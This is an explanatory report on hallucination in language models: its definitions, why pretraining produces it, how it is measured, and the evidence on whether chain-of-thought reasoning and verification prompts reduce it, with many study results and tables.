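# Chain-of-thought and verification prompting against hallucination in language models, and whether they work for images, audio and video

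## What hallucination is and what the prompts ask a model to do

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is false or unsupported output that a model presents as fact. People use the term mostly for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model may invent a birthday, a book title or a court case, and the made-up detail reads as smoothly as a real one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research with invented cases that they believed were real.

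Developers try to reduce hallucination during training and by connecting models to search engines. Cheaper methods leave the model's weights (the numbers set in training) alone and change only the prompt, the text given to the model. Some of these prompts tell the model to reason in writing before it answers, and others tell it to check an answer it has already written.

### Conflict with the world and conflict with a source

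Some hallucinations contradict facts about the world, as when a model says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. Others contradict a source in the prompt, as when an article reports that a company's revenue missed analysts' expectations and the model's summary says it exceeded them. Both examples come from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) set out the usual terms, which are factuality hallucination for a conflict with the world and faithfulness hallucination for a conflict with the source or the instructions.

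Researchers can disagree about whether an answer is a hallucination because they judge it against different sources. Suppose the prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where he lives. If the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address, the reply is wrong according to the prompt but correct about the real world. Liu and colleagues therefore want every test to specify what counts as true, which part of that the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. An answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those rules. Claims that the rules cannot settle count as unknown, so this definition is slightly more lenient than the one above.

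A model that has misreported an article can, in principle, catch the mistake by rereading the prompt, because the right answer is there. Rereading the Nobel question would not reveal the answer, because the name Jon Fosse does not appear in it. A prompt that fixes the first mistake may therefore do nothing for the second, and a claim that some method "reduces hallucination by 40%" means little unless we know which kind the test measured.

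### Why a wrong name comes as easily as the right one

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit a huge collection of text. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true. That hardly matters for spelling and grammar, since almost every page repeats the same patterns. But while a model can learn from millions of sentences that a date follows "was born on", none of them helps with the date for a person the text never covered. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues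 (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version in *Nature*, turn this into a theorem. They mix valid statements half and half with random errors and use the model's own probabilities to sort them, accepting a statement if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The share that this test misjudges is err_iiv ("is it valid"). The rate at which the model itself generates errors then obeys

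err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid answers and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, which is usually small after pretraining.

For example, suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the test rejects every date, including the correct one. It misclassifies the valid half of the mixture, so err_iiv is 1/2 and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

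Models hallucinate most about rare facts, for a related reason. If many facts appear exactly once in the training text, many others of the same sort probably never appear. Kalai and colleagues show that, for facts without any pattern, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since the training text repeats it constantly. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found a pattern consistent with this in *FActScore*, which checked statements in short biographies written by ChatGPT against Wikipedia. The share of statements that Wikipedia supported fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer in training text.

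The theorem covers only models straight out of pretraining. Later training can teach a model to abstain, that is, to decline to answer or say that it does not know. For this reason, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, though common scoring rules discourage abstention by rewarding guesses. Rarity also doesn't explain every hallucination. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though published papers usually get several mentions online. Kalai and colleagues suspect that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

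A language model writes token by token, and its own words become part of the text it continues, so a wrong name early on can affect every later sentence. Min and colleagues found that statements late in a biography were less accurate than early ones, and they give two explanations. One is that early errors spread in this way. The other is that biographies open with nationality and profession, which the training text mentions most.

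### Reasoning before the answer

Chain-of-thought prompting uses the same mechanism. If the model writes intermediate steps first, its answer continues from those steps rather than from the question alone.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022) used worked examples to get models to write out their reasoning. Ordinary prompts of the time showed a model a few questions with their answers, and these prompts added the working. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the answer states that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11 before it gives 11. The model then had to solve a new problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 after plain examples and 9, the correct answer, after worked ones. Eight worked examples more than doubled the scores of the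 largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Models well below about 100 billion parameters (weights) gained nothing, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

The team also tested why writing out the steps helped. They had the model write a row of dots instead of the steps, to see if extra computation was enough. They also moved the reasoning after the answer, to see if the worked examples only helped the model recall relevant knowledge. Both variants scored about the same as ordinary prompting. The second test is the closest the paper comes to studying factual recall, but the connection is weak because word problems are seldom hard due to a missing fact.

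In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then fed the question and the model's response back with a second prompt such as "Therefore, the answer is". With an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic set MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

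The phrase did not help on questions that rely on general knowledge. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. The rise from 12.7% to 54.8% on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require combining several facts, is an artefact of the closing prompt. With a plainer one, the model scored 54.3% without any reasoning.

Researchers developed chain-of-thought prompting for arithmetic, logic puzzles and some commonsense questions, not to make models more truthful. Wei and colleagues list better factual accuracy among the open problems, and the method was only later used against hallucination. The survey *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) recommends reasoning for hallucinations that come from bad inference, and document search for those that come from missing knowledge, such as the unknown birthday.

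Developers train reasoning models to write a reasoning trace, the text between the question and the final answer, without being instructed to. They usually do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. OpenAI's o1-preview of 2024 was an early example, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are later ones. Experiments with these models are harder to interpret because a reasoning model differs from an older model in both its training and the text it writes, and either could change its error rate.

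### Checking after the answer

Verification prompting starts from a draft, which further prompts make the model check for mistakes and revise. These prompts may simply ask the model to check its answer, or they may follow a fixed procedure such as chain-of-verification, in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions. The source of the information used in the check matters most. If it comes from the same model, the model judges whether Murakami is right using the same weights that made Murakami probable. The check can also compare repeated samples. Three different birthdays in three attempts are a good sign that the model is guessing, although a model that gives the same wrong date every time would pass. Outside evidence, such as documents, databases or tool results, can provide information that the weights lack.

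### How researchers measure factual accuracy

Precision is the share of the items a model gives that are correct. If a model lists ten novels by an author and she wrote seven of them, its precision is 70%. Precision doesn't account for what the model left out, so a list of only two novels, both correct, scores 100%.

FActScore, from Min and colleagues, extends the idea to running text. It splits a response into atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information each, and looks up every one in a chosen source. With A as the list of atomic facts in a response,

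score = (number of facts in A that the source supports) / (number of facts in A)

and the model's FActScore is the average over all prompts that it did not decline. The splitting matters because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. On biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the source, ChatGPT scored 58.3%. PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, managed only 71.5%.

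FActScore counts a statement as supported only if Wikipedia backs it, so a true detail that Wikipedia omits counts against the model. Because the score measures precision, a method can also raise it by making the model write less. Any claim that a prompt improved FActScore should therefore include the number of facts left in the output.

Short-answer tests avoid the splitting. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions with one indisputable answer each, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. It includes only questions for which at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong, so scores on it are a poor guide to performance on everyday questions. Each response is graded as right, wrong or "not attempted", which is abstention. A false claim makes a response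 wrong even if it is hedged, so a model that names the right footballer but adds that another may have scored too is marked wrong.

The three outcomes have to stay together. Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini had higher overall accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it gave almost four times as many false answers. Of the questions each model attempted, o4-mini got about 21% right, compared with 43% for GPT-5-mini.

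SimpleQA has an error rate of about 3%, by its makers' estimate, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. This kind of test is still hard for newer models. AA-Omniscience tests factual recall in economically relevant fields, and the best accuracy listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 68%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

### When the input or the output is not text

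All these prompts work by making a model produce more text. Wei and colleagues thought that chains of thought might suit "any task that humans can solve via language", and it is not obvious that looking at a photograph is such a task. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. When it describes a photograph wrongly, the source it contradicts is a picture rather than text. Writing more might make the model draw on the picture again, but it might also make the model build on a misreading or drift towards what such photographs usually show.

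An image generator turns a description into a picture, so its output is not text. A hallucination in the picture is content that contradicts the request or the facts behind it. Written reasoning can settle what the picture should contain, but the system still has to draw it. The same doubt applies to audio and video, as input or as output, and the second half of this report examines whether the methods work beyond text.

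## How reasoning before answering changes the recall of facts

Reasoning before answering makes newer models better at recalling simple facts, such as the name of the tenth king of Nepal. It is hard to see how reasoning could help with such a question, since there is nothing to calculate and the name is either in the model's weights or it isn't. In 2022, the prompt "Let's think step by step" raised arithmetic scores but did not help on general knowledge. In newer models, some of the benefit remains even when researchers replace the reasoning with meaningless text.

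### The same model with reasoning on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, hybrid models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Each model's weights are the same in both modes, so it has the same facts to draw on. The models answered two sets of 1,000 questions without web search. One set was SimpleQA Verified, and the other came from EntityQuestions, which fills in templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" and "Who is [X] married to?".

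For each question they sampled up to 100 answers in each mode and computed pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n samples are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the samples are all wrong. If 5 of 100 samples are right, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 42%. The score for a whole test is the average over its questions.

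Reasoning can raise pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, in two ways. It can make a model settle more often on an answer that it already gave in, say, a third of its attempts, or it can bring up answers that the model would almost never give without it. If only the first happens, the advantage of reasoning shrinks as k, the number of attempts, grows, because a hundred attempts without reasoning will produce the answer anyway. In most earlier studies of mathematics and code, the advantage disappeared in this way. For facts, it persisted in all three models on both datasets, and it often grew. With Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k.

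Pass@k is a generous measure. Pass@100 gives a model full credit even if 99 of its 100 answers are wrong, whereas a user gets only one answer. Random guessing would also score well if a question had few possible answers, so it matters that Gekhman and colleagues picked templates with very many possible answers.

They also averaged the relative improvement over all k up to N = 100, giving larger k more weight:

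Ω(N) = Σ k × (pass@k with reasoning − pass@k without) / (pass@k without) ÷ Σ k

By this relative measure, the weaker models gained most, and all three models gained more on SimpleQA Verified than on EntityQuestions. However, the measure favours low starting scores, because a rise from 10% to 20% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%.

About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified ask for a single fact. Reasoning helped no more on the questions marked as multi-step or as requiring reasoning than on the others, and for Gemini-2.5-Pro the data are compatible with no gain on them at all. That subset is small, so the comparison is rough, but it does not support the idea that reasoning helps here by breaking problems into steps.

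### Meaningless text also helps

A language model passes every token through the same fixed number of layers. Extra tokens between the question and the answer let the model do more computation, and the answer can draw on the results at all of those positions. So a reasoning trace might help regardless of its content.

To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original trace. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With its normal reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions. The repeated phrase therefore produced most of the gain for a single answer, but no amount of filler text matched real reasoning over the whole range of k.

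Training may have made the model better at answering with reasoning switched on, which could explain some of this effect without the extra tokens. To test this, the team ran a version with "Let me think." written only once. It did worse than the version that repeated the phrase, so length itself matters. On SimpleQA Verified, however, results improved only up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

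One question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, the model incorrectly answered 2019. With reasoning, it correctly answered 2018, although the trace contained only a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search that the model could not run. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but answered incorrectly with the single phrase.

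Early studies found no such effect. The row of dots that Wei and colleagues tested in 2022 made no difference, and a 2023 post from Redwood Research, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, reported the same for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman reviewed these results in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) and left open whether larger models would do better.

In Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer competition mathematics questions immediately. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included filler such as a string of numbers. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested thirteen models on arithmetic and four-digit multiplication, using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Many models improved, and Gemini 3 and Claude Opus improved the most, but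 GLM-5 did not improve significantly on either task.

The models changed, but it is less clear which part of their development made the difference. Training models to produce long reasoning traces does not seem to be required, because *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found the effect in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had reinforcement learning for chain-of-thought. The filler had an effect only when it came between the question and the answer, which fits the explanation above, because a model cannot work on a question it has not yet read. Copying the model's internal state at the filler positions from one example into another also swapped the answers accordingly. The tasks included fact retrieval, so the paper is good evidence that models can perform computation on facts at tokens that carry no meaning.

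The choice of filler still matters. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), full stops worked best for a small model on general-knowledge questions and line breaks on science questions. Using more than 64 padding tokens, which normally fill empty space in a batch of inputs, severely reduced the performance of every model except one.

### Related facts as a bridge

Real reasoning beats filler over many attempts, so its content must matter too. The traces for these questions list candidate answers, describe searches and mention related facts, but seldom contain logical steps. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts help the model recall the answer, and called this effect factual priming. They borrowed the idea from psychology, where thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier to remember.

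This is hard to test because a trace often states the answer. The team had a language model extract the facts from each trace and delete any that only repeated the question or gave away either the correct answer or the one the model had chosen. They then gave the remaining list to Gemini-2.5-Flash with reasoning switched off. In a control run, they instead gave it a meaningless sentence repeated to the same length.

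The question about Nepal shows how this works:

- Without reasoning, the model answered Jitari Malla, which is wrong.
- With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev.
- With reasoning off and the list of facts in the prompt, but without the entry for the tenth king, it still answered correctly.
- With filler of the same length instead of the list, it named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king.

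The list makes the question easier, because few texts describe Birendra as "the tenth king" but many presumably mention who came after whom. One could object that going through a list is itself step-by-step work, so the averages are more convincing than this example. On both question sets, the model did better with the facts than with filler of equal length, even with reasoning off. When the team replaced the trace with the short list and left reasoning on, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as with its full reasoning, with much less text. A stricter filter that removed every mention of the answer reduced the benefit, but the facts still helped more than the filler.

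### Facts the model has and facts it lacks

Neither mechanism can help a model recall a name it did not learn in training. How much reasoning can improve factual accuracy therefore depends on how many of the model's errors concern facts it has stored.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate the two cases without looking inside the models. They built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions each, and collected eight answers per question from 13 models. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original Wikipedia text up to the word before the answer. One passage says that three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money along with a bassist, and the model must supply the name Bobby Paterson. In a second version, the same text ends with a direct question. They counted a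 fact as stored if the model, with reasoning off, got more than half of its gradable answers right on either version.

To count as knowing the fact, the model must answer each of four questions correctly more than half the time, without the helpful text. Two ask who the bassist was, each worded differently, and two ask the reverse, which band Bobby Paterson formed with the others. Calderon and colleagues had the model answer these questions with and without reasoning.

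| Model | Stored | Known without reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Stored but still not known | Share of failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 34% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 21% |

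The three middle columns cover only stored facts. The last column takes the stored facts that the model could not recall without reasoning and gives the share it could recall with reasoning. Calderon and colleagues put this share at 40–65% for models trained to reason.

Reasoning recovered far fewer of the facts that a model had not stored. The paper gives 5–15% in one passage and 5–20% in another. The wider range is closer to its full results, which work out at about 4% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 19% for GPT-5-mini. These percentages rest on few cases. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, lacked only about 40 of the facts. A correct answer in these cases may be a lucky guess, an inference from other facts, or a stored fact that the test missed.

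The results point to failed recall, rather than missing knowledge, as the cause of some errors about rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages, only five points fewer than from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning, however, it recalled just 63.3% of the stored facts from the unpopular pages, against 84.6% from the popular ones. Reasoning added 20.1 points for the unpopular pages and 11.3 for the popular ones. Similarly, GPT-5 gained 19 points from reasoning on reversed questions, compared with 12 on direct questions.

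The 95% storage figure for leading models can't be extended to all facts. Even an obscure Wikipedia page is better documented than a private person's birthday, and the theorem from the previous section still applies to facts that training never covered. The test for whether a model knows a fact is also harder than the test for whether it has stored it, since it requires four successes out of four rather than one out of two. A model that can name the bassist but not the band fails the harder test, so the table makes recall look somewhat worse than it would be for a user who only asks about the bassist.

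The last two rows matter most for anyone who hopes to get these gains from a prompt. GPT-4.1 and Gemma3 have no special training for reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompting with them. It recovered much less. The Gemma3 models became more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight attempts but less likely to give it consistently, which looks like greater variety in the answers rather than better recall. Models trained to reason improved on both counts. The families also differ in size and training data, so this doesn't prove that the reasoning training is responsible, but it suggests that a prompt alone provides only part of the benefit.

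### When the recalled facts are false

A model that lists related facts before it answers can get those facts wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash with web search to check every fact in the same model's reasoning traces, up to 100 per question. They kept the traces whose facts they could verify and called a trace clean if all of its facts were correct. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of clean traces ended in the right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces that contained a false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

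Those gaps exaggerate the harm, because obscure questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers. The team therefore compared traces with and without false facts within each question. They took questions with at least ten traces of each kind, left out those where both kinds were always right or always wrong, and plotted the success rate of the traces with false facts against that of the traces without them. If false facts made no difference, the slope would be about 1, but the fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

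This is weaker evidence than it seems. A success rate based on ten traces is a noisy estimate, and noise in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line even if there is no real effect. A second analysis gives a better idea of the size. For each question, the team calculated how often the model would be right if it used only certain traces:

| Traces used | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
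| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that mention facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Choosing clean traces improved accuracy by 3.4 and 2.9 percentage points, which the paper reports as relative gains of 12.2% and 5.1%. On SimpleQA Verified, two thirds of the improvement came from picking traces that mention any facts. The method is hard to recommend as it stands because it needs many samples and a search engine, and someone with a search engine could look up the answer instead.

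### Early mistakes and what follows them

The idea that one false statement leads to others is older than reasoning models. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer in one step, such as whether 9677 is prime. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745. In fact 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered that it isn't. Across three sets of 500 questions, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Zhang and colleagues called these errors snowballed hallucinations, because the models had the knowledge to avoid them but made them to stay consistent with a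 wrong first answer.

Reasoning first should help here because the model no longer has to give its answer in its first word. With the prompt "Let's think step by step", the models answered every question about US senators correctly, and error rates fell to 10% or less on prime numbers and 30% or less on flight connections. About 95% of the answers GPT-4 still got wrong included a false reasoning step that it could identify as false in isolation.

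Later work confirms that errors cluster in long answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared how often models make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim and after a supported one. The ratio of the first rate to the second rose from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model tested to 1.71 in the one with 8 billion parameters. The title somewhat understates the reliability of large models. Their ratio is higher partly because they err far less often after a supported claim (29% of the time, against 74% for the smallest), and they also err less often after an unsupported one.

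Developers train reasoning models to backtrack, and in mathematics and logic these models often recover from a bad start. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct traces from nine open-weight models, inserted a false statement or other disruption and let each model continue. Most recovered almost every time. In one example, the inserted sentence made a false claim about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9, and the model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. Such expressions of doubt seem to help. Paraphrasing a trace to sound more certain lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. However, every model had already solved all of the problems, and most of the disruptions affected a single step.

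Harder conditions give worse results. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, started models off with a complete but wrong solution. Accuracy dropped sharply, and adding "But wait, let me think again" recovered only part of the loss. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined 484 wrong answers to mathematics problems and attributed 89% to an early error that the model never recovered from. That figure covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how many early errors the models fixed.

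A false statement can also come from the prompt. *PHRBench* (2026) added background information to questions in science and programming, and 18 models scored 7.7 points lower on average when that information contained an error than when it was true. GPT-5.2 fell from 61.6% to 44.7%. Its responses averaged about 45 tokens, which left little room for a visible correction. Across the models, few responses both corrected the error and reached the right answer.

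The test closest to plain factual recall is in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked about the technical documents that define internet protocols, where they could check every claim. Reasoning traces that ended in a hallucination contained about twice as many moments of reflection as correct ones (9.3 against 4.4). Harder questions may cause both more reflection and more hallucinations, but the reflection clearly didn't correct the answers. The researchers then corrected errors within the hallucinated traces and let the model continue. It accepted 72% of the corrections, but only 22.5% of the cases ended without the hallucination.

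The contrast with mathematics makes sense because a model can check a calculation against the numbers in the problem, but the prompt contains nothing that contradicts a false date. More reasoning may only add support for that date. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" within one trace, and longer traces repeated such wrong guesses more often, frequently with invented details.

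## Reasoning when the model does not know the answer

A model that cannot recall a fact can guess or abstain. Reasoning affects both recall and that choice, which is a large part of why some studies find that reasoning reduces hallucination and others find an increase.

### How accuracy and hallucination can rise together

Suppose three models answer the same 100 factual questions. The numbers are invented.

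| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, reasoning off | 30 | 20 | 50 | 20% | 29% |
| Small model, reasoning on | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40% | 67% |
| Large model | 60 | 18 | 22 | 18% | 45% |

With reasoning on, the small model attempts 30 more questions. It gives 10 more right answers, which raises its accuracy by a third, and 20 more wrong ones, which doubles its hallucinations.

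Researchers use "hallucination rate" for both of the last two columns. Dividing false answers by all questions gives the chance that a user receives a false answer. Dividing them by the questions not answered correctly shows how often a model makes something up when it fails to give the right answer. Models can rank differently on the two rates. The large model gives fewer false answers than the small one with reasoning off, but its rate in the last column is higher because it has fewer failures to divide by.

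The factual recall test AA-Omniscience uses the second definition. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the model had an accuracy of about 53% on this test and a hallucination rate of 88%. The hallucination rate covers only the remaining 47% of questions, so the model gave a false answer to about 41% of all questions.

An earlier set of figures caused more alarm. In April 2025, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reported results on PersonQA, an in-house set of questions about people:

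| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct ones and more false ones. If both columns are shares of all questions, the numbers fit this explanation, since o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. o4-mini did worse than o1 on both measures, which OpenAI attributed to smaller models' more limited knowledge. All three are reasoning models, so we can't tell from the table whether reasoning was the cause.

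### Longer reasoning mostly changes how often a model answers

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng made 14 reasoning models think for longer without web search. The models answered 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people look up, and 824 from FRAMES, whose questions often require combining facts ("What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?").

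OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini have a setting for reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a budget of thinking tokens. For the DeepSeek and Qwen models, the team added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning. The team instructed most models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". The study measures hallucinations as a share of all questions.

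More reasoning barely changed accuracy for most models. o4-mini wrote over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy stayed almost the same. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3–5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, then nothing more at high effort. The Gemini models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but the smallest budget had often cut them off before they finished.

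Hallucinations often increased with longer reasoning. The share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b between the shortest and longest reasoning. It fell for two models, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by over 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

Most of this came from a change in how often the models abstained. Of the questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong only at high effort, it had abstained on 95.0% at low effort, so longer reasoning mainly replaced "I don't know" with a wrong answer and rarely replaced a right answer. The improvements came mostly from the opposite change. Of the questions that Grok-3 mini got wrong only at low effort, it abstained on 93.1% at high effort and answered the rest correctly.

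A model may abstain because it runs out of tokens, rather than because it has detected that it lacks the answer. When asked about the size of a bail bond, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached its 256-token limit while still planning how to find the answer, and abstained. With 512 tokens, it finished its reasoning and confidently gave a wrong figure.

Zhao and colleagues also tried taking the most common answer from 15 separate attempts. This reduced hallucinations in all five models they tested, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini, but again mostly because the models abstained more. On SimpleQA, 74% of the errors GPT-5 mini avoided this way became abstentions.

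### Turning reasoning on helps more than extending it

These results seem to conflict with the previous section, where reasoning improved recall. The difference is that Gekhman and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Zhao, Hooi and Ng mainly compared more with less. When they also switched reasoning off, or to "minimal" for the GPT-5 models, they got these results on SimpleQA:

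| Model | Right, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Abstained, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% |

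Only GPT-5 attempted more questions and still gave fewer wrong answers. Qwen3-8B had the largest drop in hallucinations, 47 points, because it abstained on two thirds of the questions, not because it got more of them right. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 30% of the questions it attempted without reasoning and 32% with it, so its answers were about as reliable as before. It looks like the worst case because it answered many more questions with reasoning.

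The effect of reasoning can look very different depending on how the hallucination rate is defined. On FRAMES, reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy from 14.6% to 64.9% and its wrong answers from 10.4% to 15.4% of all questions. As a share of the questions it did not answer correctly, wrong answers rose from 12% to 44%. By this second definition, reasoning more than tripled GPT-5's hallucination rate, even though the model became far more useful.

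Reasoning looks more useful when the answer depends on inference than when it depends on recalling an obscure fact, such as a date. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 11 models on seven medical tasks. Chain-of-thought prompting significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to over 97%. Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge.

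### A limit on what reasoning can add

Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical reason why thinking longer cannot supply a missing fact. Let A be the correct answer, c the question, p̂ the trained model, T everything it writes while reasoning and R its final answer. Without outside evidence, A can influence R only through the model:

A → p̂ → T → R

The mutual information I(A; R | c) measures how much the final answer reveals about the correct one. A standard result, the data-processing inequality, states that later steps in such a chain cannot add information, so

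I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

If the correct answer is equally likely to be any of m candidates, the chance of not answering correctly is then at least

1 − (I(A; p̂ | c) + log 2) / log m

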